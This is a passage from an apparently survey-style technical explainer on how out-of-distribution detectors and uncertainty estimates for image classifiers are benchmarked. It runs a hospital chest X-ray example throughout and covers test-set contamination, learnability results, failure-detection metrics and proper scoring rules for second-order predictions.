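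| Detector | ImageNet, same OOD set | ImageNet, withheld OOD set | CIFAR-100, same OOD set | CIFAR-100, withheld OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to OOD data | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One tuned constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary values | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear fit to all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting to all the features appears to improve the AUROC by 14 points, but on a withheld OOD set the AUROC is 6 points worse than with no fitting. The inputs to the fit mattered more than the number of adjustable values, because some inputs reveal which class an image resembles, and each OOD set resembles some classes more than others. A much larger network fitted to the same 13 summary values gained little on withheld sets, but its AUROC didn't drop sharply as it did with the fit to all the features.

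Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a similar dependence. When they kept only the feature directions that were best for detecting one OOD set, detection improved for that set and worsened for others. Modest tuning seems harmless, however. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they chose a single constant on an OOD set reserved for tuning and then tested on other sets.

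### Near and far

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 partly because the choice of test sets had become chaotic. They compared the data sets in more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent pattern. They also criticise earlier work for tuning detectors on the test images themselves. Their benchmark fixes the in-distribution data and the OOD test sets, and it supplies separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not occur in the tests. (In their own first version, some OOD training classes had overlapped with the test classes.)

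Researchers divide the OOD sets into near and far. For a CIFAR-10 network, the near sets contain photographs of other objects, and the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes cover a wide range, which makes similarity harder to define, so researchers call a set near if existing detectors do badly on it.

The full comparison covers about 40 methods. These are the AUROCs of six detectors that need no special training.

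| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of the six detectors on ImageNet and the worst by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it beats softmax by more than 10 points on the far sets but only about 2 on the near ones. Researchers who tested only on far sets could therefore report a large advance, and Zhang and colleagues say that most OOD sets in the earlier literature were far sets.

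Training the network differently can matter as much as changing the detector. AugMix, which trains on blends of altered pictures, raised ASH's near AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2 to 82.2, almost twice ASH's original lead over softmax. The type of network matters too. ASH and ReAct both did much worse on two transformers than on the convolutional network in the table. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) attributes the inconsistency of such detectors to differences in the values they edit. Detectors that rescale these values can fail when the network does not first set the negative ones to zero.

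Test designers also have to decide how to count a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. A second version of the ImageNet test adds corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and newly collected pictures of known classes to the in-distribution side, so flagging them counts as an error. Most detectors' near AUROC falls by more than 10 points, including softmax's, which drops from 76.0 to 60.8. GradNorm, a detector based on the gradients of the network's last layer, trails softmax by three points in the ordinary test but leads it by two in this version.

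### Known objects in the unknown set

The test also assumes that the OOD images contain nothing familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. The table gives the share that showed an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes, excluding unclear cases.

| OOD test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
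| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlapped with an ImageNet class, as hayfields in Places did with "hay". In other cases, individual images happened to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures.

These images can lower the better network's score. One photograph of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, had oranges in the background, and orange is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer identified the oranges with high confidence, while an older convolutional network labelled the animal a squirrel monkey with low confidence. The benchmark counted only the older network as having detected an OOD image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the transformer's FPR95 improved by 25.6 points with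 softmax and 33.2 points with Mahalanobis, so the gap between the two detectors changed as well.

Contamination also limits the score that a correct detector can reach. In SSB-hard, one of the two near sets in OpenOOD's ImageNet test, 41.6% of the images contain known objects. If a detector gives these images the same scores as ordinary ImageNet pictures and flags all the truly OOD images, it ranks the OOD images correctly in every comparison and the others in half. Its AUROC is then 58.4% + 20.8%, or about 79%, and its FPR95 is about 40%. This calculation is strict, since it treats a small object in the background like the main subject of a photograph. Even so, an AUROC between 70% and 80% on this set may be less poor than it looks.

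Bitterwolf and colleagues made a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves. They recommend reporting results for each class because an average can hide complete failures. Their best combination, the Mahalanobis detector with a transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet, failed to flag 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it often classified as bagels.

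They added 17 "unit tests" made of simple artificial images, such as plain black ones, which a broken camera might produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the test's images as familiar. With one modern convolutional network, Mahalanobis accepted every black image, while softmax accepted none. ViM, Mahalanobis and a relative of Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, although they were among the better detectors on natural photographs.

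Even after the objects are cleaned up, a detector may react to the style of the OOD photographs instead of their content if they come from a different source. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) therefore took all their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's thousand classes come from. They spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and another six removing mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

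Researchers tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. On OpenImage-O, a dataset from another source, ASH had an average AUROC of 90.1, compared with 84.6 for softmax. Most of this apparent progress disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where ASH had 79.5, softmax had 79.8, and the best of the nine was less than one point ahead of softmax.

Style seems to explain much of it. Yang and colleagues measured how often each detector gave a photograph of an unknown object a higher OOD score than an artistic rendition of a known one. Softmax did so 48% of the time, slightly below chance, and energy only 39%. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the network still recognised with 98% confidence. ViM rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, but the zoomed-in version as more familiar than only 62%.

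ImageNet-OOD probably also contains some known objects, because six hours for 31,807 images leaves less than a second for each. NINCO is cleaner in that respect but mixes several sources. The benefit of newer detectors also differs between the two datasets. Mahalanobis beat softmax by a clear margin on NINCO with the transformer mentioned above, but was 15 points worse on ImageNet-OOD with convolutional networks. Both studies are consistent with the gains depending on the network, but neither supports a claim that one detector is better in general.

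### Which detectors lead now?

More recent comparisons have not produced an overall winner. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used statistical tests to find the group of detectors that could not be told apart from the best one. They grouped the OOD sets into near, middle and far by measuring distances between images with a separate network. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near sets, and scores based on distances in feature space became more competitive further out. On transformers, the leading group consisted mainly of detectors that measure how well an image's features can be rebuilt from the usual directions of variation. (They ranked detectors by AURC and AUGRC, so their results aren't directly comparable with AUROCs.)

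Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe an experiment in which Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one ImageNet network, using eight out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, and no detector was best for every version.

This instability may be partly predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly a network groups the features of each class, and used this to predict which detectors would suit the network, without any OOD images for it. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another. The predictor's choices had a 55% to 80% smaller shortfall from the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did. The images were fairly small, so it isn't yet known how well the method works at the scale of ImageNet.

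Ensembles do well in some tests and poorly in others. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods on an ImageNet benchmark, with three runs per method. Deep ensembles and CreRL, a method that outputs a set of probability distributions, clearly beat a single network on far sets. Evidential networks, close relatives of the prior network that looked promising on the iris flowers, were among the worst. But in *OOD-RL-Bench*, ensemble disagreement had an average AUROC of only 72.0, against 87.4 for the leading detector. Gillis and Trappenberg also judge several single-network methods based on feature distances to be among the best for OOD detection, with much less computation than an ensemble, but they base this on earlier publications rather than a new comparison.

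The highest scores now come from detectors built on networks trained on pictures and text together. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes one with an average AUROC of 97.4 on four popular OOD sets for ImageNet and 82.0 on near-OOD sets. The 97.4 is suspiciously high. The four sets include Places and Textures, and if these are the versions that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, many of their images contain objects from ImageNet classes. A detector that treated those images like ordinary ImageNet pictures could then average no more than about 89. To reach 97.4, a detector would have to give many of them higher OOD scores than it gives ordinary ImageNet pictures.

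Random variation is a smaller problem than the choice of data. Changing the order of the images five times moved that detector's results by about 0.05 points on the popular sets and 0.5 on the near ones. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-10, the near AUROC varied between training runs by about 0.3 points for softmax, 1.0 for ASH and 2.4 for Mahalanobis. Switching from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet moved ASH from well below softmax to above it. A few methods are far less stable, such as OpenGAN, which trains an extra network to detect unusual features and varied by more than 15 points on the far sets. The ImageNet results come from a single run per method, so they don't show how much of ASH's two-point lead on near sets is due to chance.

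Complex detectors can thus beat softmax by a wide margin on far sets. Some also do so on near sets, where the unfamiliar classes resemble the known ones, when the network has been trained extensively on other images. For an arbitrary network, softmax is hard to beat on near sets. In 2025, Li and colleagues still called it "highly competitive" on both older and newer benchmarks.

Our hospital has an additional difficulty, because its network was trained only on chest films. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) points out that detectors that do well on networks trained on very varied pictures, such as CIFAR and ImageNet, do worse when all the training images come from one field, such as medical imaging. Medical benchmarks don't settle which detector is best. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, in one benchmark no score beat softmax across all sources of failure, and in another the detectors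 based on features did best. The hospital would learn more by testing a few detectors on its own network with images it has collected of knees, tumours and faulty exposures, provided it keeps some of these kinds of image out of the tuning.

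## Does a high detection score show that a network's uncertainty is good?

Researchers often use OOD detection to grade uncertainty methods as well as detectors. They reason that a network has learned nothing about inputs unlike its training data, so it should be less certain about them. By this reasoning, if its uncertainty separates knee films from chest films with an AUROC of 0.95, the uncertainty must be good. Hofman and colleagues describe this expectation for epistemic uncertainty, which they think should be higher on data from a domain absent from the training data.

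A high detection score is weak evidence that a network's uncertainty is good, because detecting inputs from another data set is a different task from ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Detection is convenient to test because researchers know which data set each image came from, whereas no data set records the correct epistemic uncertainty.

### The best possible detector

Suppose we knew exactly how common each kind of film is in the in-distribution data, $p_{\text{id}}(x)$, and in the OOD data, $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. We want the detector that catches the most OOD films while flagging at most 5% of the familiar ones. Flagging films of kind $x$ uses up $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ of that allowance and catches a share $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ of the OOD films. The catch per unit of allowance is therefore

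$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

If a detector flags films with a ratio of 2 and lets through films with a ratio of 4, it can use the same allowance to flag the second kind instead and catch twice as many OOD films with it. Such swaps keep helping until the detector flags films in order of their ratio, highest first. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The same order is best for every allowance, so it also gives the highest possible AUROC.

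*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the loss. A network's chance of error depends on the labels and on the network itself. An example with three kinds of chest film shows how much the ratio and the chance of error can differ. The network's chance of error on each kind is the same everywhere.

| Kind of film | Share at the first hospital | Share at a hospital with a children's ward | Ratio | Share at a lung clinic | Ratio | Chance that the network is wrong |
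|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, clear | 70% | 35% | 0.5 | 21% | 0.3 | 2% |
| Adult, faint shadow | 25% | 5% | 0.2 | 75% | 3 | 45% |
| Child | 5% | 60% | 12 | 4% | 0.8 | 10% |

An uncertainty score equal to the last column ranks errors as well as any score can. Used to detect OOD films, it has an AUROC of 0.60 when those films come from the hospital with the children's ward and 0.76 when they come from the lung clinic. The best detector for the hospital with the children's ward ranks children's films highest and films with faint shadows lowest, and has an AUROC of 0.80. When the OOD films come from the clinic, the same detector's AUROC is 0.26, far worse than chance.

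The AUROC therefore depends partly on which OOD data the evaluator picked. Hofman and colleagues give this warning too, although they use the test. They trained ensembles on CIFAR-10, used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, and computed epistemic uncertainty in three ways from the same networks. The version based on log loss had an AUROC of 0.860, and the version based on whether the predicted classes agree had 0.762. Someone who looked only at detection would have discarded the second version, yet it was the best of the three at choosing which new examples to label in experiments on other data.

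### What a classifier has no reason to learn

A network trained only on familiar films can't compute the ratio, because one of its two terms describes films that are not in its training data. Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors therefore measure other properties, which don't always match whether an input is OOD. Scores based on the softmax or the logits measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and scores based on features measure whether the features are unusual.

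Familiar inputs can be ambiguous, and the detection test penalises a network for being uncertain about them, even though it should be. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, and people have recorded which labels apply to each one. Li and colleagues found that networks were more uncertain about photographs with several valid labels. But when these photographs were used as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

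Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. When the softmax threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet images as familiar, 14 ImageNet networks also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images across three sets. Some OOD images contain objects from ImageNet classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found this in a quarter of the Textures set. But iNaturalist has few such images, so they can't explain why even the best network accepted 45% of that set. In a smaller demonstration, a network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

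Li and colleagues' test of a language model is less convincing evidence. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At least 95% of the sentence pairs from a collection called SNLI were treated as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have labelled many of these pairs correctly. Confidence in those answers would not be a fault, even though the pairs came from a different collection.

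Feature-based scores have similar problems. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the feature-based Mahalanobis score separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Dogs share most of the features that distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and training did not reward the network for learning features that separate cats from dogs.

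Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and an OOD set, then testing it on new images from both. They call this classifier an oracle because ordinary detectors have no access to OOD examples. Even the oracle could not separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD cleanly. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those features. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so that claim is a little too strong, but the error still suggests that the features overlap.

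Detectors also use too many features. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined familiar and OOD features, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The network already contained the useful information, but finding it required images from the same OOD set the detector was meant to detect.

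Flaws in a benchmark can make this gap look larger than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose OOD set included a class the network had been trained on, and reports that correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Such a mistake doesn't explain why a network confuses dogs with cats, however.

### Can ensembles, outliers or larger networks help?

Ensembles may not solve this problem, even though their disagreement is supposed to measure missing knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that this epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while knee images remain just as unfamiliar to a network trained on chest images. They illustrate this with a Laplace approximation, which puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. They applied it to the last layer of a network that classifies aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more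 training data, the distribution narrowed, and detection got worse until it was close to that of a single network.

The argument is strongest for a simple model like this one. A whole deep network can fit the same chest films in many ways that give different predictions on knees, so the members of an ensemble might keep disagreeing about knees however many chest films they are trained on. But training on chest films doesn't guarantee that they will disagree.

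Another approach, outlier exposure, supplies the missing information by training the network to give all classes equal probability on a collection of outliers. When Li and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved on most sets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift fell by more than 10%. A hospital that used this method might detect more knees but misread more films from older machines.

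Adding a class for "anything else" has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not reliably hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. *AP-OOD* (2026) proposes a detector that can learn from outliers, and likewise warns that the detector's boundary may be in the wrong place if those outliers differ from the inputs it receives in deployment.

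Larger networks and more varied training data help, but even the largest network in Li and colleagues' comparison, trained on internet-scale image data, had more than 5 points of oracle error on ImageNet-OOD. Some gains come from seeing the test classes in advance. Detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of its images, while accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Accuracy isn't a reliable substitute for a detection test. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) finds that reaching a basic level of accuracy usually helps detection, but that elaborate training for more accuracy can harm it.

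Generative models, which learn how common different inputs are, do not avoid the problem, because they estimate only the ratio's denominator. A more accurate model of the familiar data can therefore give worse detection. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 is as unusual as 2, and the AUROC is 0.86. Under a badly wrong model that centres the familiar data far below zero, larger numbers are more unusual, and because larger numbers are also more likely to be OOD in this example, the AUROC rises to 0.92.

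In practice the results are mixed. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator, failed badly on textures in Li and colleagues' tests but did fairly well on iNaturalist. For recordings of brain activity, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that only generative methods, not classifier-based scores, reliably detected realistic covariate shifts.

### When is detection learnable?

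These experiments don't settle whether a better detector could succeed everywhere. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that none can. The paper considers a fixed family of rules, such as all networks of a certain size, and a set of possible situations, each combining a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples and no OOD ones, comes as close as we like to the lowest error the family allows, in every situation and for every share of OOD inputs.

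Their first obstacle is overlap, where the same inputs can come from either distribution. Suppose one kind of film makes up 10% of the familiar films and 30% of the OOD ones, and a share $\alpha$ of all arriving films is OOD. Flagging this kind causes errors on a share $0.1(1-\alpha)$ of all films, and letting it through causes errors on $0.3\alpha$, so flagging is better only if $\alpha$ is above 25%. Familiar training films contain no information about $\alpha$, so the algorithm's choice will be wrong for some values of $\alpha$, however many training films it gets. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap makes detection unlearnable whenever the family contains one rule that is perfect on the familiar inputs and another that is perfect on the OOD inputs, such as a rule that flags everything.

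Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Across all situations without overlap, detection is still unlearnable if three conditions hold:

- for every input, the family contains a rule that flags it;
- there is a limit to how many inputs the family can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way (its VC dimension is finite);
- there is no limit to how many inputs a rule in the family can accept.

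Networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when inputs can vary continuously. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection across all these situations is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but even 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels allow about $10^{241}$ images. The theorem is of little practical use because it guarantees only that some sufficiently large network would work.

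Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some settings. If the familiar data can have only finitely many possible distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution, the family must contain a single rule that is almost as good as possible both on the familiar inputs and on every OOD distribution under consideration. Detection is also learnable, under mild further conditions, if a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from OOD ones. Knee films may be far enough from chest films to meet this requirement, but a chest film showing a new disease may look almost the same as one showing a known disease. Fang and colleagues call the theory for such cases an open problem.

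*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs, but the best ranking still depends on which OOD inputs arrive, as with the children's ward and the lung clinic.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They let the required number of examples depend on the data instead of fixing one number for all situations. Even then, a lack of overlap between in-distribution and OOD data isn't enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates the two kinds of data, or if they don't overlap and the density of either one varies smoothly enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and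 benchmarks may have such properties, which would explain why detectors often work.

A high detection score is little evidence that a network's uncertainty is good. When a minimum distance separates out-of-distribution images from in-distribution ones, a detector can tell them apart by measuring each image's distance to the nearest training image. This method doesn't use the network's probabilities, so it could succeed even if they were completely wrong.

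### Why detect unfamiliar inputs anyway?

A hospital may want to find misfiled knee X-rays whether or not detecting them reveals anything about the network's uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defends detection as a safeguard and a way to call in human oversight. Li and colleagues reply that developers often want a network to cope with a mild shift, such as a new scanner, and that flagging every shifted film works against that aim. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different shifts. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that some covariate shifts make the task impossible even though the classes are the same. For example, if a chest film is too overexposed to show the lungs, a correct diagnosis still exists, but the network should not try to give it.

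Detection tests also catch gross failures, such as accepting black images. Passing an easy test can be useful too. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes a detector for a network that outlines lung tumours. Among the scans in which the network outlined only a small volume, the detector flagged all 33 from a kidney collection and all 27 from a pancreas collection. This is decent evidence that the detector can flag scans of the wrong organ, but it doesn't show whether the detector can identify the lung scans that the network outlines badly.

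When a shift leaves the task possible, how easily it is detected can be a poor guide to how much harm it does. *CURE-OOD* (2026) studies models that predict cancer patients' survival from scans, under changes in how the scans were taken. It measures harm as the drop in the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by survival. Across 16 combinations of task and shift, the rank correlation between this harm and one detector's performance was only 0.05. Some shifts that did little damage were easier to detect than others that did a lot.

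*VLA-Scope* (2026) provides a similar example from robotics. It tests models that turn camera pictures and written instructions into robot movements. Its detector separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions with an AUROC of 0.945. But the robot failed in 27.5% of runs when the layout of objects had changed and in 77.5% when the camera had changed, so knowing only that conditions were unfamiliar was not enough to estimate how likely the robot was to fail. The detector also classified 216 of the 1,400 unfamiliar runs as familiar, and the robot failed in 45 of those.

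Relying on AUROC can also lead an evaluator to discard useful uncertainty scores. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, includes detectors whose average AUROC was close to chance. Yet in the median setting, every detector in its risk-coverage analysis was better than random at choosing which predictions to withhold.

### Testing whether a score catches failures

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, propose labeling each test input by whether the network's answer is wrong, whatever the cause, rather than by the input's source, as the usual detection test does.

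Suppose the network reads 1,000 films from each of two hospitals and makes 100 errors at the first and 200 at the second. A score that only identifies the hospital has a perfect AUROC for detecting films from the second hospital, but an AUROC of only about 0.60 for detecting errors. Flagging every film from the second hospital would catch 200 of the 300 errors but also withhold 800 correct answers.

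Jaeger and colleagues also object that research on misclassification, selective prediction, OOD detection and predictive uncertainty uses separate tests, so methods with the same purpose are rarely compared. They add that OOD research mostly tests new classes, although networks also fail on familiar classes that look different. They recommend that all these fields use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which reflects accuracy as well as ranking.

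They applied this to six main data sets, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and CIFAR images. The shifts included corruption, new subgroups of known classes, and new classes. For the new classes, they counted every answer as a failure and left out the network's errors on familiar images. The table gives some of the results for a vision transformer, with the AURC as a percentage (lower is better).

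| Test data | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, unshifted | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet objects, new subgroups | 10.5 | 12.0 | 15.9 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 7.1 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 6.3 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
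| House numbers, with CIFAR-100 as new classes | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

Softmax confidence, from one pass or averaged over Monte Carlo dropout, was best or nearly best on all the unshifted data and on every shift without new classes. The two scores from OOD research did better mainly when the new classes were very different from the old ones. Jaeger and colleagues write that this advantage disappears when the new classes are similar to the old ones, but their results are more mixed. Mahalanobis beat softmax when CIFAR-10 supplied the new classes for CIFAR-100, but did much worse when the new classes were animals held out of the wildlife photographs, scoring 36.0 against softmax's 26.7 (lower is better).

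The experiment also tested the reasoning behind using detection to evaluate epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic part of the dropout networks' entropy did not do better than the aleatoric part when new classes arrived, as it should have if epistemic uncertainty is the kind that rises on foreign inputs. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, the AURC (lower is better) was 45.3 with the epistemic part and 42.9 with the aleatoric part.

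Rounding may explain some earlier results in which new detectors beat softmax. Computers usually store softmax confidences with 32 bits, and very high confidences can all round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's AUROC for detecting errors was 85.9 with 32 bits and 94.9 with 64. A new detector could easily score above 85.9 without being better than softmax with 64 bits.

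The comparison included no deep ensembles and few of the detectors that lead current OOD benchmarks, so it doesn't show that softmax is the best available score. Traub and colleagues later showed that the AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. The result also depends on how many inputs of each kind the evaluator includes, and unlike an ordinary detection test, this one needs correct labels for the shifted data. But the test measures how well a score warns that an answer is likely to be wrong, which is what most people want from an uncertainty score.

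Suppose one film in a thousand at our hospital is a knee, and the network is wrong on 15% of chest films. A thousand films would then include one knee and about 150 misread chest films. An uncertainty score could flag every knee and still miss nearly all of the network's errors.

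## Can a network's estimate of its own ignorance be checked against a ground truth?

Researchers can check a network's estimate of its own ignorance against a ground truth, which tests the estimate more directly than a detection test does. To construct that ground truth, they need several labels per input, a great deal of computation, or artificial data whose probabilities they chose. Each kind of ground truth defines "ignorance" slightly differently, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

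Ordinary labels are not enough to check a network's estimate of its own ignorance, as an example with two coins shows. The first coin is known to be fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance, and nobody has looked. The correct probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. The uncertainty is aleatoric for the first coin and epistemic for the second, because looking at the second coin would remove it. Telling the two cases apart from tosses takes at least two tosses of the same coin.

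| Result of two tosses | Fair coin | Coin with two identical sides |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 50% |

Two tosses of the fair coin agree half the time, while two tosses of the other always agree. An ordinary test set has only one diagnosis per film, which is like tossing each coin once.

### Why single labels can't reward honesty

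A classifier usually outputs one probability per class. A second-order prediction is a probability distribution over such outputs. For the fair coin, it should put all its weight on a 50% chance of heads. For the other coin, it should put half its weight on a 0% chance and half on a 100% chance. Prior networks and evidential networks output second-order predictions directly, and the members of an ensemble together approximate one.

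Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined a common way to train such networks, which applies an ordinary loss to every probability in the second-order prediction and takes the weighted average. If the ordinary loss is the Brier score, the honest prediction for the second coin always scores 1, because half its weight is on the right answer, with a penalty of 0, and half is on the wrong one, with a penalty of 2. A false claim that the coin is certainly fair always scores 0.5, which is better. With this kind of loss, the best prediction after one head and one tail is complete certainty that the coin is fair, just as it would be after a million of each.

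The usual remedy is to add a penalty for predictions that are far from uniform. The network then reports some uncertainty, but the penalty strength the developer chooses affects how much. Bengs and colleagues see a more basic problem. Labels are random draws from the class probabilities, so they can be used to estimate those probabilities. Estimating a second-order distribution the same way would require random draws of the probabilities themselves, but the true probabilities for any given film are fixed.

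Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then asked whether some other loss could work. Suppose a forecaster's real belief is $Q$, and they report $\hat Q$. If $L(\hat Q, y)$ is the loss when the label is $y$, the loss they should expect is

$$S(\hat Q, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[L(\hat Q, y)] = \sum_y \bar p(y)\, L(\hat Q, y)$$

where $\bar p(y)$ is the average probability of $y$ under $Q$. The loss depends on the report and the label but not on $p$, so averaging over $p$ only replaces each $p(y)$ with its mean.

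A loss is proper if the honest report has the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Both coins have a mean of 50%, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. A report that is uniquely best for one coin is therefore uniquely best for the other. But the honest reports for the two coins are different, so no loss on single labels can be strictly proper.

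The theorem in the 2023 paper is different, because it concerns losses that are merely proper. For classification, it states that no loss with finite values is proper if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss changes almost continuously with the report, and for every class, one report has a lower loss than another exactly when it gives that class a higher mean probability.
2. For some class $y$, a report $\bar Q$ has a lower loss than a report $Q$ although it gives $y$ a lower mean probability, and

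$$\sum_{k \neq y} \left[L(\bar Q, k) - L(\bar Q, y)\right] \;\le\; \sum_{k \neq y} \left[L(Q, k) - L(Q, y)\right]$$

With two classes, the second condition implies that $\bar Q$ has a lower loss than $Q$ whichever class occurs. A forecaster who believed $Q$ would always get a lower loss by reporting $\bar Q$, so the loss can't be proper.

The first case is wrong as stated. A counterexample with two classes is the loss that takes the Brier score of the report's mean probability. This loss is continuous and falls exactly when the mean probability of the correct class rises, yet it is proper because the Brier score is proper. The proof requires a report whose mean probability $m$ is below a certain bound, but for this loss the bound is $m/2$, so no such report exists.

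The counterexample doesn't make second-order training work, because this loss gives the honest reports for the two coins the same score. The loss is proper, but it provides no incentive to report the spread honestly. Bengs and colleagues also acknowledge that their two conditions do not cover every loss, but the stronger conclusion, that no loss on single labels is strictly proper, doesn't depend on either condition. A network's second-order predictions may still be good for some other reason, such as a sensible prior assumption, and a test with more information could show this.

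### Scoring several answers together

One such test requires a joint prediction, which gives a probability for every combination of several labels. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network could give each animal 50% because it predicts that people will disagree, or because it has had too little training to predict which animal everyone would choose. The probability it gives to two people choosing the same label is higher in the second case.

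An ensemble of $M$ networks can make joint predictions by multiplying each member's probabilities and then averaging over the members:

$$\hat P(y_1, \dots, y_\tau) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_m(y_t \mid x_t)$$

In the earlier example, where four networks all answer 50% for an X-ray, the joint probability that two patients with this same X-ray both have pneumonia is 25%. When two networks answer 95% and two answer 5%, that probability is (0.95² + 0.05²)/2, or about 45%.

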